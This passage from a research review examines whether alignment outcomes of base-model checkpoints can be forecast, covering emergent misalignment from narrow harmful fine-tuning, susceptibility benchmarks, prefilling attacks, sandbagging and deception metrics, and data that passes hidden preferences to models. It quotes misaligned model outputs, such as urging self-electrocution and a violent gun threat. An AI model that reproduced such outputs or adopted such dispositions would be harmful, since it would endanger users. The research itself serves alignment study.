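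A single measurement of sensitivity may also be unreliable. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) made tiny changes to the weights of a small model at different points in pretraining, then continued training both the original and the altered copy. After 200 more steps, the two copies' updates differed by 96% of their size when the change was made at step 2,000, but by 4% when it was made at step 4,000. Changing the optimiser's stored state instead of the weights gave a similar pattern, so the weights alone do not determine how sensitive a checkpoint is. Both checkpoints come from very early in training, when large swings are less surprising, but a developer should still measure several neighbouring checkpoints rather than rely on one.

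### What a trial with SFT alone can miss

A trial that uses only SFT, the easiest stage to run in miniature, can rank base models wrongly if RL comes next. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a review of research on predicting post-training, cites 2025 work in which checkpoints with higher SFT scores ended up weaker after the same RL.

Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, propose a mechanism. They used GRPO, an RL method that generates a group of answers to each problem and rewards the ones that beat the group's average. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and each group has *g* answers, the variance of this learning signal is

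p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

With groups of eight answers, the average variance of rewards within a group is 0.22 when the chance of success, *p*, is 0.5, but only 0.017 when *p* is 0.02. If all eight answers fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. Too much SFT can make a model's answers so similar that in most groups they all fail or all succeed. Aphale and Liu gave a 3-billion-parameter coding model different amounts of SFT, then applied GRPO to each version. As SFT got longer, the share of problems that the final model solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 81% to 48%. This is a reason to choose the amount of SFT in a trial carefully, but all the versions came from one base model, so it isn't evidence about which base models are easier to train.

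The same problem affects alignment. Lu and colleagues' copies of OLMo-2-1B, which differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, looked almost the same after SFT on 100,000 examples, so even a much larger trial than the one described above would not have separated them. During DPO, the copy with safety text started slightly behind the copy with web text on refusals, then overtook it, so stopping a trial early in DPO could have led to choosing the wrong copy. The pattern also appeared in Pythia-1B, where refusals fell by 25 points in the web-text copy and 11 in the safety-text copy during DPO, although those copies were less evenly matched after SFT.

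When Lu and colleagues used RL on arithmetic instead of DPO, both copies reached about 59% accuracy, but the web-text copy lost much more of its refusal behaviour. Progress on the training task would therefore not have revealed the difference either. A trial should include a short version of every stage in the planned recipe, with a test for misbehaviour after each one.

### Trials that measured alignment

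Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, also compared the alignment of checkpoints from one OLMo-3 32B run after identical fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they gave these checkpoints simple prompts with a misleading pattern. One test lists addition and subtraction problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then adds a problem whose answer breaks the sequence. Accuracy on this test was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

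Wen and colleagues then picked a checkpoint that did consistently well on the tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did poorly, at 4.9 trillion. They fine-tuned both on the same 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tested them with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful reply and the model continues it. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoints from pretraining and midtraining.

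The prompts identified the better-aligned checkpoint before any fine-tuning, which is encouraging for forecasting. But the researchers chose the two checkpoints as extremes and added only a few others from nearby, all from one training run. The result shows that prompts like these can separate a very good checkpoint from a very bad one, but not whether they can rank the ones in between. It also means that a trial on one checkpoint may be of little use for predicting the behavior of another saved 20 billion tokens later.

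Wen and colleagues also tested seven measures based on activations or gradients as predictors of success on the misleading prompts. They chose the best layer for each measure after seeing the results, and the average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. Random numbers selected the same way reached 0.4, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Anyone who tries many layers, learning rates or thresholds in a trial should run the same kind of check.

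None of these experiments measured a full curve of misbehaviour against the amount of safety data. Anthropic's midtraining experiment came closer. It varied the amount of later alignment data, and even the smallest amount would have been enough to pick the better model. But it compared a model trained on documents about its intended behaviour with one that was not, and two ordinary checkpoints may differ much less.

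## Testing how far narrow harmful fine-tuning spreads

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on flawed answers from one narrow subject, then count how often it misbehaves on unrelated questions. If models that misbehave more often after this training also respond differently to alignment training, the count could help predict how easily a base model can be aligned. But it is not obvious whether a developer should prefer a base model with a high or low count.

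### The original finding

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that already had safety training, on programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical, legal and financial advice, and on examples of reward hacking.

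After narrow harmful fine-tuning, a model can look badly affected or almost unaffected depending on the questions it is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original experiment's headline misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions the team had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the average alignment score for "What is your wish?" was 66 out of 100 after training on insecure code and 98 after training on secure code. For a message from a user who has had enough of her husband, the scores were 91 and 93.

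### How to measure susceptibility

A full test needs three models: the starting model, a copy fine-tuned on flawed answers, and a matched control fine-tuned on the same prompts with harmless answers. The control is needed because any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4o scored 75.5% before fine-tuning, 63.5% after training on insecure code, and 83.0% after training on secure code, which was the control. The insecure-code model therefore scored 12 points below the starting model but 19.5 points below the control.

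The test questions must come from outside the training domain, because a model trained to give bad medical advice has only learned its task if it gives more of the same. Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 questions on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They sorted the questions into 15 subject categories and, for each fine-tuned model, removed those that shared a subject with its training data. For example, they didn't score a model trained on insecure code on requests for malware.

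Tests of how far misalignment spreads may need to vary the task as well as the subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on flawed answers for twelve combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. A model trained on bad medical advice will therefore probably score higher for misalignment when asked for advice on other subjects than when asked for summaries, so every candidate should face the same mix of tasks.

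The last step is to turn the rates into a score. Let r₀, r_F and r_B be the misbehaviour rates of the starting model, the copy trained on flawed answers and the benign control. EMERGE divides the rise by the headroom, which is the largest rise that was possible:

Δ_F = (r_F − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. Computing Δ_B for the control in the same way and subtracting it gives

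Δ_F − Δ_B = (r_F − r_B) / (1 − r₀).

In EMERGE, fine-tuning raised Gemma-4-31B's deception rate from 70.3% to 82.6% and Qwen3-32B's from 57.2% to 71.3%, averaged over all the flawed datasets. Qwen's rise was larger, at 14.1 points compared with 12.3. However, the score divides each rise by the gap between the starting rate and 100%, which gives 0.123 / 0.297 = 0.41 for Gemma and 0.141 / 0.428 = 0.33 for Qwen. (The published scores are 0.425 and 0.334 because the team normalised each result before averaging.) Normalising therefore reverses the order of the two models. Both orders are valid, but a developer should decide which one matters before seeing the results and report the raw rates as well.

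The published EMERGE scores measure how far each model shifted from its starting point, not how far it differs from its control. The team ran the controls separately and found an average shift of −0.02, compared with 0.23 for the flawed datasets, so subtracting the control would change little in most cases. The exception is deception, which benign training reduced by an average of 0.11. The gap between flawed and benign training on deception was 0.54.

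### Checks for lost coherence, lost capability and failed training

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that look like misalignment. For example, a model that forgets facts will give more false answers without becoming less honest. EMERGE therefore counts only answers that a judge model rates as coherent, and it measures capability on three benchmarks covering science questions, arithmetic and instruction following. It treats a capability loss of more than five percentage points alongside a rise in misbehaviour as a warning.

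Fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B by 26.5 percentage points. Because the misbehaviour rates exclude incoherent answers, the model's rates before and after fine-tuning cover somewhat different sets of questions. Domingues and colleagues recalculated the shifts using only the questions they could score both times, and the ranking of the results did not change.

A low score can also mean that the fine-tune did not work. Two of EMERGE's datasets teach a behaviour that the benchmark also measures, hallucination in one case and sycophancy in the other. The researchers could therefore check whether each model had learned what it was taught, at least on subjects absent from the training data:

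| Model | Average susceptibility | Change in coherent answers (points) | Change in capability (points) | Rise in hallucination when taught it | Rise in sycophancy when taught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 | 0.995 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 | 0.974 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 | 0.831 | 0.455 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 | 0.479 | 0.832 |
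| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 | 0.672 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 | 0.930 | 0.535 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

The two models with the lowest susceptibility barely showed the behaviours they were taught. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this may be because Qwen3.8-27B uses ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and their LoRA fine-tune left much of the other 48 unchanged. They confirm that training converged, so the model may instead have learned the flawed answers so narrowly that they did not carry over even to new subjects, which would be real resistance. Testing the models on the subjects they were trained on would show which explanation is right. The existing check is also rough, with only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy.

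The amount of training also affects how far misalignment spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules. Runs that reached a lower loss on the financial data generally scored worse on alignment outside finance. Two base models are therefore hard to compare if they fit the flawed data to different degrees. One remedy is to divide the change in behaviour outside the training domain by the change inside it, which separates how far the behaviour spread from how well the model learned it.

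### GPT-4o and 12 open models

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, from May 2026, tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separately on secure code, with two random seeds. The test has 240 unfinished sentences, which both base and chat models can complete. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it wrote about confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life. A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment, and the susceptibility score is the secure-code average minus the insecure-code average.

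Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Three others showed a significant effect with only one seed. These three appear from their names to be base models, so their results are the most relevant to a developer choosing between checkpoints. The table lists them alongside post-trained models of the same family and size.

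| Base model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Post-trained model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 |

DeepSeek's post-trained model was about twice as susceptible as its base version, but in the Llama and Qwen pairs the base model was more susceptible. If post-training can move the score in either direction, a base model's susceptibility is a poor predictor of the finished model's. Three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, and scores vary a lot between seeds. Llama-3.1-70B's score doubled from one seed to the other.

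The count of two in 12 also depends on statistical significance, not effect size. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's first result, 1.34, was not significant, while Qwen3-235B's smaller 1.02 was. The analysis excluded completions that consisted of code. A base model just fine-tuned on code may write a lot of it, which may have left few completions to analyze.

Larger models were more susceptible on average, with a correlation of 0.67 between parameter count and score across the 13 models. This correlation depends mostly on the models with more than 200 billion parameters and is very uncertain. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, the correlation was 0.90 and all 12 models they tested became significantly misaligned. However, their test covers harm and human safety, which training on bad medical advice teaches directly, so part of this effect is the models simply learning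 the task they were trained on.

Models with higher initial alignment scores fell further after training on insecure code (the correlation between initial score and change was −0.60). This does not show that good alignment is brittle, because a model with a high initial score has further to fall, and random error in that score, which is also used to calculate the change, strengthens the correlation. The initial score did not significantly predict the gap between insecure and secure training (correlation −0.15). Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a similar amount of harm whatever the initial score.

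In the same experiments, misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning. In the runs that ended with a significant effect, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. That checkpoint came after 8 of 40 steps for DeepSeek-V3.1 and after 36 for its base version, so a 30-step test would have shown a large effect in the first and no significant effect in the second. The learning rate also matters. Cutting GPT-4o's to 3% of the default reduced its score from 2.38 to 0.56, although it still learned 97.7% of the task.

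### Eight models and 13 datasets

In EMERGE, published in November 2026, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 flawed datasets, including bad advice on cars, careers, law and medicine. They found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility; the Spearman correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.1. Leaving out the two models that barely learned the taught behaviours raises it to about 0.3, but six models are too few to distinguish that from zero. In the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model was slightly more susceptible than the 32-billion-parameter one, and the two Gemma 3 models were tied.

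The ranking was fairly stable across datasets. The average correlation between rankings from two datasets was 0.80, and dropping any one dataset left the overall order nearly unchanged. This suggests that susceptibility is partly a property of the model. But all eight models had been instruction-tuned, each with its developer's own post-training, so the ranking may reflect the post-training as much as the base models.

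Each model was fine-tuned on each dataset with only one random seed. The published confidence intervals are often just 0.01 wide, but they account only for variation from the choice of test questions. Averaging over 13 separate fine-tunes removes some of the noise between runs, so the gap between Ministral at 0.565 and Llama at 0.306 is probably real. The four models between 0.197 and 0.236 could easily rank in a different order if the experiment were repeated.

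A single average also doesn't show which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of EMERGE's behaviours, most often deception. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the original questions across the eight models, but raised discrimination by 0.18. A developer worried about deception should therefore compare candidates on deception, since the difference might not appear in an overall rate.

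### Why the two studies disagree about size

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they cover different model sizes. EMERGE includes no model above 70 billion parameters, and the correlation in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* comes mainly from models above 200 billion. Size may begin to matter somewhere between 70 and 200 billion parameters. Architecture may also explain the difference. The two open models with consistent effects are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and EMERGE excludes such models because LoRA affects them differently.

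The flawed data differs too. Both studies found that insecure code has weak effects in small and medium-sized models, while 12 of EMERGE's 13 datasets contain something else. The format of the data may explain part of this. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Across these and a third dataset, changing the format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The rate fell whether advice became code or code became advice, so code is not simply a weaker format.

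Results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct show how much the procedure can matter. The model ranked second of eight in EMERGE, but Schreiber and Goldstein found only small effects, which went in opposite directions for their two seeds. They had the model complete neutral sentences, compared the result with a secure-code control and set the learning rate separately for each model. In EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues asked questions that target particular misbehaviours, compared the result with the starting model and used one learning rate throughout. Because the studies differed in all these ways, we can't tell which difference was responsible.

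For a developer comparing checkpoints of one size, the dispute matters less than the limitations the studies share. Both measured how models differ in susceptibility, but neither varied pretraining while holding post-training constant, and neither checked whether a model's susceptibility score predicted how easy it was to align.

### Changing the pretraining mixture

Askin and colleagues tested the influence of pretraining directly, using artificial data to make it practical to pretrain several models. Each prompt is a short walk through a set of hidden steps, which the model receives only as strings of tokens. A domain determines which steps can occur and in what order, and a task is a rule for choosing which steps to repeat in the answer. Every task has two coherent answers. In the easiest task, one answer is the last step of the walk and the other is the first. The researchers arbitrarily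 labelled one kind of answer aligned and the other misaligned.

One experiment used four copies of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), each pretrained on a mixture in which 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the answers were misaligned. Every copy was then trained to give aligned answers throughout. After that, each copy was fine-tuned for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain, and tested for how often it gave misaligned answers in the other 95 combinations of domain and task.

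When the flawed fine-tune used the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18% across pretraining mixtures. When it used the hardest task, listing every step that belongs to a hidden group, the rate rose from about 7% with the least misaligned pretraining data to about 15% with the most. Stronger learning of the flawed task does not explain this increase, because the rate also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate in the combination the model was trained on. Askin and colleagues suggest that when a task is hard, a model must have seen the misaligned answers in pretraining to form representations that let them spread.

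The result is evidence that the data mixture can affect susceptibility, and that the effect depends on what the flawed fine-tune teaches. The evidence is thin because the study used only one model per mixture and two tasks. The study's rate includes any misaligned answers that the models already gave after alignment training, so part of the rise may be left over from pretraining. Even the mixture with the lowest share of misaligned answers had about a third, far more than most developers would allow in a real corpus. The answers labelled misaligned have no harmful meaning, and Askin and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds in natural language.

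Tice and colleagues ran a test in natural language by fine-tuning their four models on each of three flawed datasets. Every model became broadly misaligned every time, even the one pretrained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs, and the misaligned answers were about equally extreme across the four. A large difference in alignment priors therefore did not produce an obvious difference in susceptibility. A milder fine-tune might still have revealed one, since it is hard to rank models when all of them are badly affected.

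### Forecasting the spread from activations

If activations could predict how far misalignment will spread, a developer could avoid running the flawed fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in June 2026 on two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Before the fine-tune, they recorded each model's activations for a set of test questions and measured how strongly each activation pointed along 150 random directions. They then used a regression on these 150 numbers to predict how harmless the model's answer to each question would be after the fine-tune.

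The predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation between questions. Activations from the pretrained base model worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model, explaining 27% to 48%. For a model fine-tuned on financial advice and tested on 320 questions about harm, the typical error fell from 24 points to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

Some questions are more likely than others to get harmful answers, and the activations may only reflect what a question is about. The study compared its predictions with shuffled labels and with always guessing the average. A comparison with a classifier that uses only the question's text would show whether the model's activations improve the predictions.

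Li and colleagues, who ran the format experiment, found a simpler predictor. They averaged a model's activations over the prompts in the flawed dataset, then measured how far each test question lay from that average. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the best layer in each case and groups of up to 20 questions, and the grouping averages out much of the noise. The activations also came from instruction-tuned models rather than base models in the sense used here.

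Both methods rank questions within one model, so they can show where that model is likely to go wrong but not which of two base models will go wrong more. Comparing base models would require computing a score for each one, such as the average predicted harm over the same questions, and testing that score on models left out of the regression.

### Whether high susceptibility is good or bad

Suppose a developer has measured susceptibility properly and one checkpoint scores twice as high as another. One interpretation is that a small amount of fine-tuning is enough to undo the higher-scoring checkpoint's good behaviour. A developer who believes this should choose the lower-scoring checkpoint.

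Another interpretation is that the first checkpoint quickly learns a general character from a few examples. Training it on bad medical advice would give it a bad character everywhere, and training it on a few thousand examples of honesty might make it honest everywhere just as quickly. Post-training depends on this kind of generalisation, because no dataset covers every situation the finished model will face. A developer who accepts this interpretation should choose the first checkpoint.

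Fine-tuning on narrow good data would separate the two. The experiment would start with base models of equal size and different data mixtures, and give each the same short instruction fine-tune with no safety content. One copy of each would then train on flawed answers in a narrow domain, and another on unusually good ones, such as honest answers to medical questions that pressure the model to mislead. Both would need benign controls. The researchers would measure how far each change spread beyond medicine, then put a fresh copy of every base model through full post-training. The two interpretations make different predictions about the base models with high susceptibility:

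| Measurement | If the model is fragile | If the model generalises readily |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of narrow good data | No wider than in other models | Wider than in other models |
| Examples needed in post-training | No fewer | Fewer |
| Misbehaviour after later benign fine-tuning | Rises more | Rises no more than in other models |

The starting models should have no earlier safety training. If they did, good data might only restore old behaviour instead of teaching something new. They should also misbehave often enough to have room to improve.

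Both interpretations could be partly right. A highly susceptible model may learn character quickly, and so need less alignment data, but also lose its alignment quickly when someone fine-tunes it on something harmful.

Askin and colleagues took models that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on narrow flawed data, then fine-tuned them on good answers from a single combination of subject and task. Most combinations brought broad misalignment close to zero, even when neither the subject nor the task matched the flawed data. The effects of narrow good data can therefore spread at least as widely as those of narrow bad data. But these models had been through extensive safety training before the flawed fine-tuning, so the good data may have restored behavior they had already learned. The study also did not test whether the models most affected by bad data recovered fastest.

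In an artificial setting with six tasks, misalignment spread further to other domains when the model had already been more accurate on the task it was fine-tuned on, before the flawed fine-tune. This fits the idea that spread comes from general, reusable skills rather than from weak alignment. However, the result compares tasks within one model, so it doesn't show whether more capable base models are more susceptible.

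Tice and colleagues' four models come closest to the proposed experiment, because they shared a post-training recipe and differed in pretraining data. Their misalignment rates after post-training differed widely, yet fine-tuning on the flawed data increased misalignment in all four. If susceptibility were strongly related to alignability, the best-aligned model should have been clearly more or less susceptible than the others. It wasn't, but the comparison covers only four models, and the flawed fine-tuning may have been too strong to reveal a difference.

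Without results from a fuller experiment, a developer choosing a base model has no good reason to prefer a high score or a low one. The score is more useful to a company whose customers will fine-tune the finished model, because that company directly benefits if the model resists narrow flawed data. It should run the test after post-training, since DeepSeek's post-trained model was about twice as susceptible as its base version.

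## Separating the model's share of the outcome from the data's share

The signals described so far all measure properties of the model, but the outcome also depends on the data used in post-training. If most of the variation in outcomes comes from the data, even a perfect measurement of the model will leave most of that variation unexplained. Researchers can estimate the two shares by fine-tuning many models on many datasets and checking how much the results vary with the model and how much with the dataset.

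### Seventeen models and 32 datasets

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such experiments. AlignmentForecastBench (September 2026) has more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular kind of misbehaviour more common. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

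Ten of the datasets each teach one failure in one field, such as flattering people about bad business ideas. Six contain accurate answers on subjects like astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public post-training collections, Dolci and UltraChat. Ten of those 16 have flawed examples mixed in, at shares of 10% to 50%, and six do not. All the fine-tuning is SFT on about 1,000 examples.

To measure each failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer out of four, and sampled 20 answers to each. They count a failure as having emerged only if it passes two tests. First, the misaligned answer must become significantly more common when they compare the same questions before and after fine-tuning (a one-sided Wilcoxon test at the 5% level). With 200 questions, a rise of half a percentage point can pass, so the average rise must also exceed a floor,

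τ = μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after fine-tuning the same model on the six harmless datasets. The multiplier *K* is the smallest value that keeps false alarms on held-out harmless data at or below 5%. Some labels still depend on rises of less than one point, but excluding those cases barely changed the results.

The test set pairs the five strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with nine datasets the forecaster has not seen. The forecaster can learn only from the 12 weaker models and other datasets. Failures emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases (22%).

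Chen and colleagues use "base model" to mean the model before fine-tuning. All 17 of theirs are chat models, instruction-tuned models or hybrids that can switch reasoning on and off, according to the paper's appendix, so none is a base model in the sense used here. The benchmark therefore measures how models that have already been post-trained respond to more fine-tuning, and its results may not hold for a pretrained checkpoint.

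### How the variance splits

Chen and colleagues divided up the variation in these yes-or-no labels, using 2,336 cases from the 12 weaker models. For model *m*, dataset *d* and failure mode *f*, the label can be written as

y = μ_f + D_df + M_mf + e_mdf,

where μ_f is how often the failure emerges overall, D_df is the dataset's average effect on it, M_mf is the model's average effect, and e_mdf is what remains. They added the terms in that order and credited each with the variance it newly explained.

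| Source | Share of variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | 0.08 | Some failures emerge more often in general |
| Dataset | 0.33 | Some datasets cause a failure in most models |
| Model | 0.19 | Some models develop a failure on most datasets |
| Remainder | 0.40 | Particular combinations of model and dataset, and noise |

The first three shares are upper bounds, because the analysis explains cases with averages taken from those same cases. With 20 datasets, 12 models and 16 failure modes, it fits about 300 dataset effects and 180 model effects, and some of these will match noise by chance. Applying a standard correction to the published figures lowers the dataset's share to roughly 0.26 and the model's to 0.15, and raises the remainder to 0.51. The remainder is also an upper bound on how much depends on particular combinations, because it includes labeling errors.

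The order of the terms also favours the datasets. Not every model was trained on every dataset, so the two effects partly overlap, and the overlap is counted as part of the dataset effect.

A developer choosing a base model usually plans to use the same post-training data for every candidate, which removes the dataset's share of the variation. Within one dataset and one failure mode, the remaining variation is 0.19 + 0.40 = 0.59, and the model's average effect makes up about a third of it. A signal that gives each model a single score per failure mode, whatever the data, could therefore have a correlation of at most about 0.57 with these outcomes (the square root of 0.19/0.59), or about 0.48 after the correction. The correlation could be higher on one dataset, but it would then be lower on others.

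The model's share is also hard to interpret. Each model has its own floor τ, so a model whose answers drift a lot after harmless fine-tuning needs a larger rise before a failure counts. Part of the 0.19 may come from this rule, and part from the developers' own post-training, which differs between models. EMERGE measured rates instead of yes-or-no labels and found that models ranked in a similar order across flawed datasets, so the model's share could be larger in other settings.

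### A forecaster with one feature from the model

Chen and colleagues also built a forecaster, a logistic regression on four features. Two of the features describe the data. To compute them, GPT-5 samples the dataset and writes a short report on its problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rates from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushes a model towards each failure. The highest rating serves as a measure of how broadly the dataset corrupts a model.

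| Feature | Varies with | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| How often the failure emerged in the training cases | Failure mode | +0.96 |
| Highest rating across all failure modes | Dataset | +2.40 |
| Rating for the failure in question | Dataset and failure mode | −0.50 |
| Model's rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning | Model and failure mode | −0.19 |

The researchers standardised the features, so the weights are comparable. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can raise one's weight and lower the other's with little effect on its forecasts. Dropping the specific rating leaves the forecasts just as good. The weight of −0.50 therefore does not mean that data aimed at a failure makes that failure less likely.

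The forecaster's AUROC was 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. Frontier language models that received a description of the case and 100 training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance, at 0.448.

The model-side feature, the rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning, contributes very little to this success. By itself, it had an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than random guessing. Removing it from the full forecaster lowered the AUROC only from 0.797 to 0.782, while removing both ratings of the data lowered it to 0.736. (The full forecaster's AUROC is slightly below 0.801 here because these comparisons used less training data.)

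The relationship between starting rate and emergence also changes sign. Failure modes with higher starting rates emerge more often, but within a single failure mode, the models in which it emerged tended to have started with slightly lower rates.

That reversal is largely a product of how the benchmark defines its outcome. If r₀ and r₁ are a model's misbehaviour rates before and after fine-tuning, the outcome depends on the rise, r₁ − r₀, and

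cov(r₀, r₁ − r₀) = cov(r₀, r₁) − var(r₀).

The correlation between a model's starting rate, r₀, and its rise during fine-tuning is negative whenever models that start one point higher finish, on average, less than one point higher. Suppose two models start at 2% and 6%, and fine-tuning takes both to 10%. The first has risen by eight points and the second by four, so the first looks more vulnerable even though both finish at the same rate. Random error in r₀ also pushes the correlation in the negative direction. Typical starting rates are only about 3%, so a lack of room to rise does not explain the negative correlation.

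A forecaster given only the failure mode's frequency and the model's starting rate had an average AUROC of 0.700 within failure modes. The frequency is constant within a failure mode, so the starting rate must account for the whole score, with lower rates treated as riskier. Much of this signal probably comes from measuring the outcome as the final rate minus the starting rate, and the test had only five models. The result therefore doesn't give a developer who cares about the final rate a reason to prefer a checkpoint that misbehaves more at the start. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues, the one with the lowest starting rate also had the lowest final rate.

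The evidence for the feature's weight is also weak. The weight is statistically significant (p = 0.003) if every case counts as independent, but cases that share a dataset tend to have similar outcomes, and clustering by dataset raises p to 0.09. Clustering by model would be a stricter test, because the starting rate takes only one value per model and failure mode, and there were only 12 models to learn from.

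The other three features have the same value for every model on a given dataset and failure mode, so only the starting rate can rank models. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is. Its AUROC of 0.801 is encouraging for a developer screening data but is almost no help in choosing a model. A better model-side signal could still exist, since they did not try probe separability, steering efficiency or small fine-tuning trials. They name a stronger signal from the model as the clearest way to improve the forecaster.

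### Using results from weaker models

Forecasters can also look at what the same data did to other models. Chen and colleagues asked three frontier language models to forecast, and gave them a table of results from models weaker than the target that had been fine-tuned on the same dataset. The forecasters' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven did not help.

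This result is encouraging for testing post-training data on small models, because even one run on a weaker model noticeably improved the forecast. The weaker models did not have to belong to the target's family. However, the table needs real fine-tuning runs, and the four-feature forecaster did better without any results from the dataset.

Choosing between base models is harder. Results from weaker models mainly add information about the dataset, which is the same for every candidate. To learn about the candidates, a developer would need to pretrain a smaller model on each candidate's data mixture, then post-train all the smaller models on the same data. If one came out better aligned, that would be some reason to prefer the candidate with the same mixture. The benchmark cannot show whether it would be a good reason, because its weaker models differ from the targets in much more than size.

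### Simulating fine-tuning inside the model

Other methods run the data through the model before training on it, to try to capture how the two interact. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) record the untrained model's activations at the last token of every training example and average them at each layer. They add this average, multiplied by a strength *α*, to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The method resembles steering, but it uses the data as it is instead of contrasting good and bad examples.

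They tested it on data that looks harmless but passes on a hidden preference to models trained on it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite animal, leader or place.

| Preference in the data | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
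| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were good. The third had the right direction but was far too small, and the fourth had the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the New York data raised it slightly relative to that control. The method seems to miss changes that come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the data's content.

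Wang and colleagues predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on each of four apparently benign or code-only datasets. Their method correctly identified the riskier of the two instruction datasets and the riskier of the two code datasets. But across all four, the predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.6. The actual rates differed by only six points, so this result is weak evidence against the method, but it doesn't support using the method to rank datasets of different kinds.

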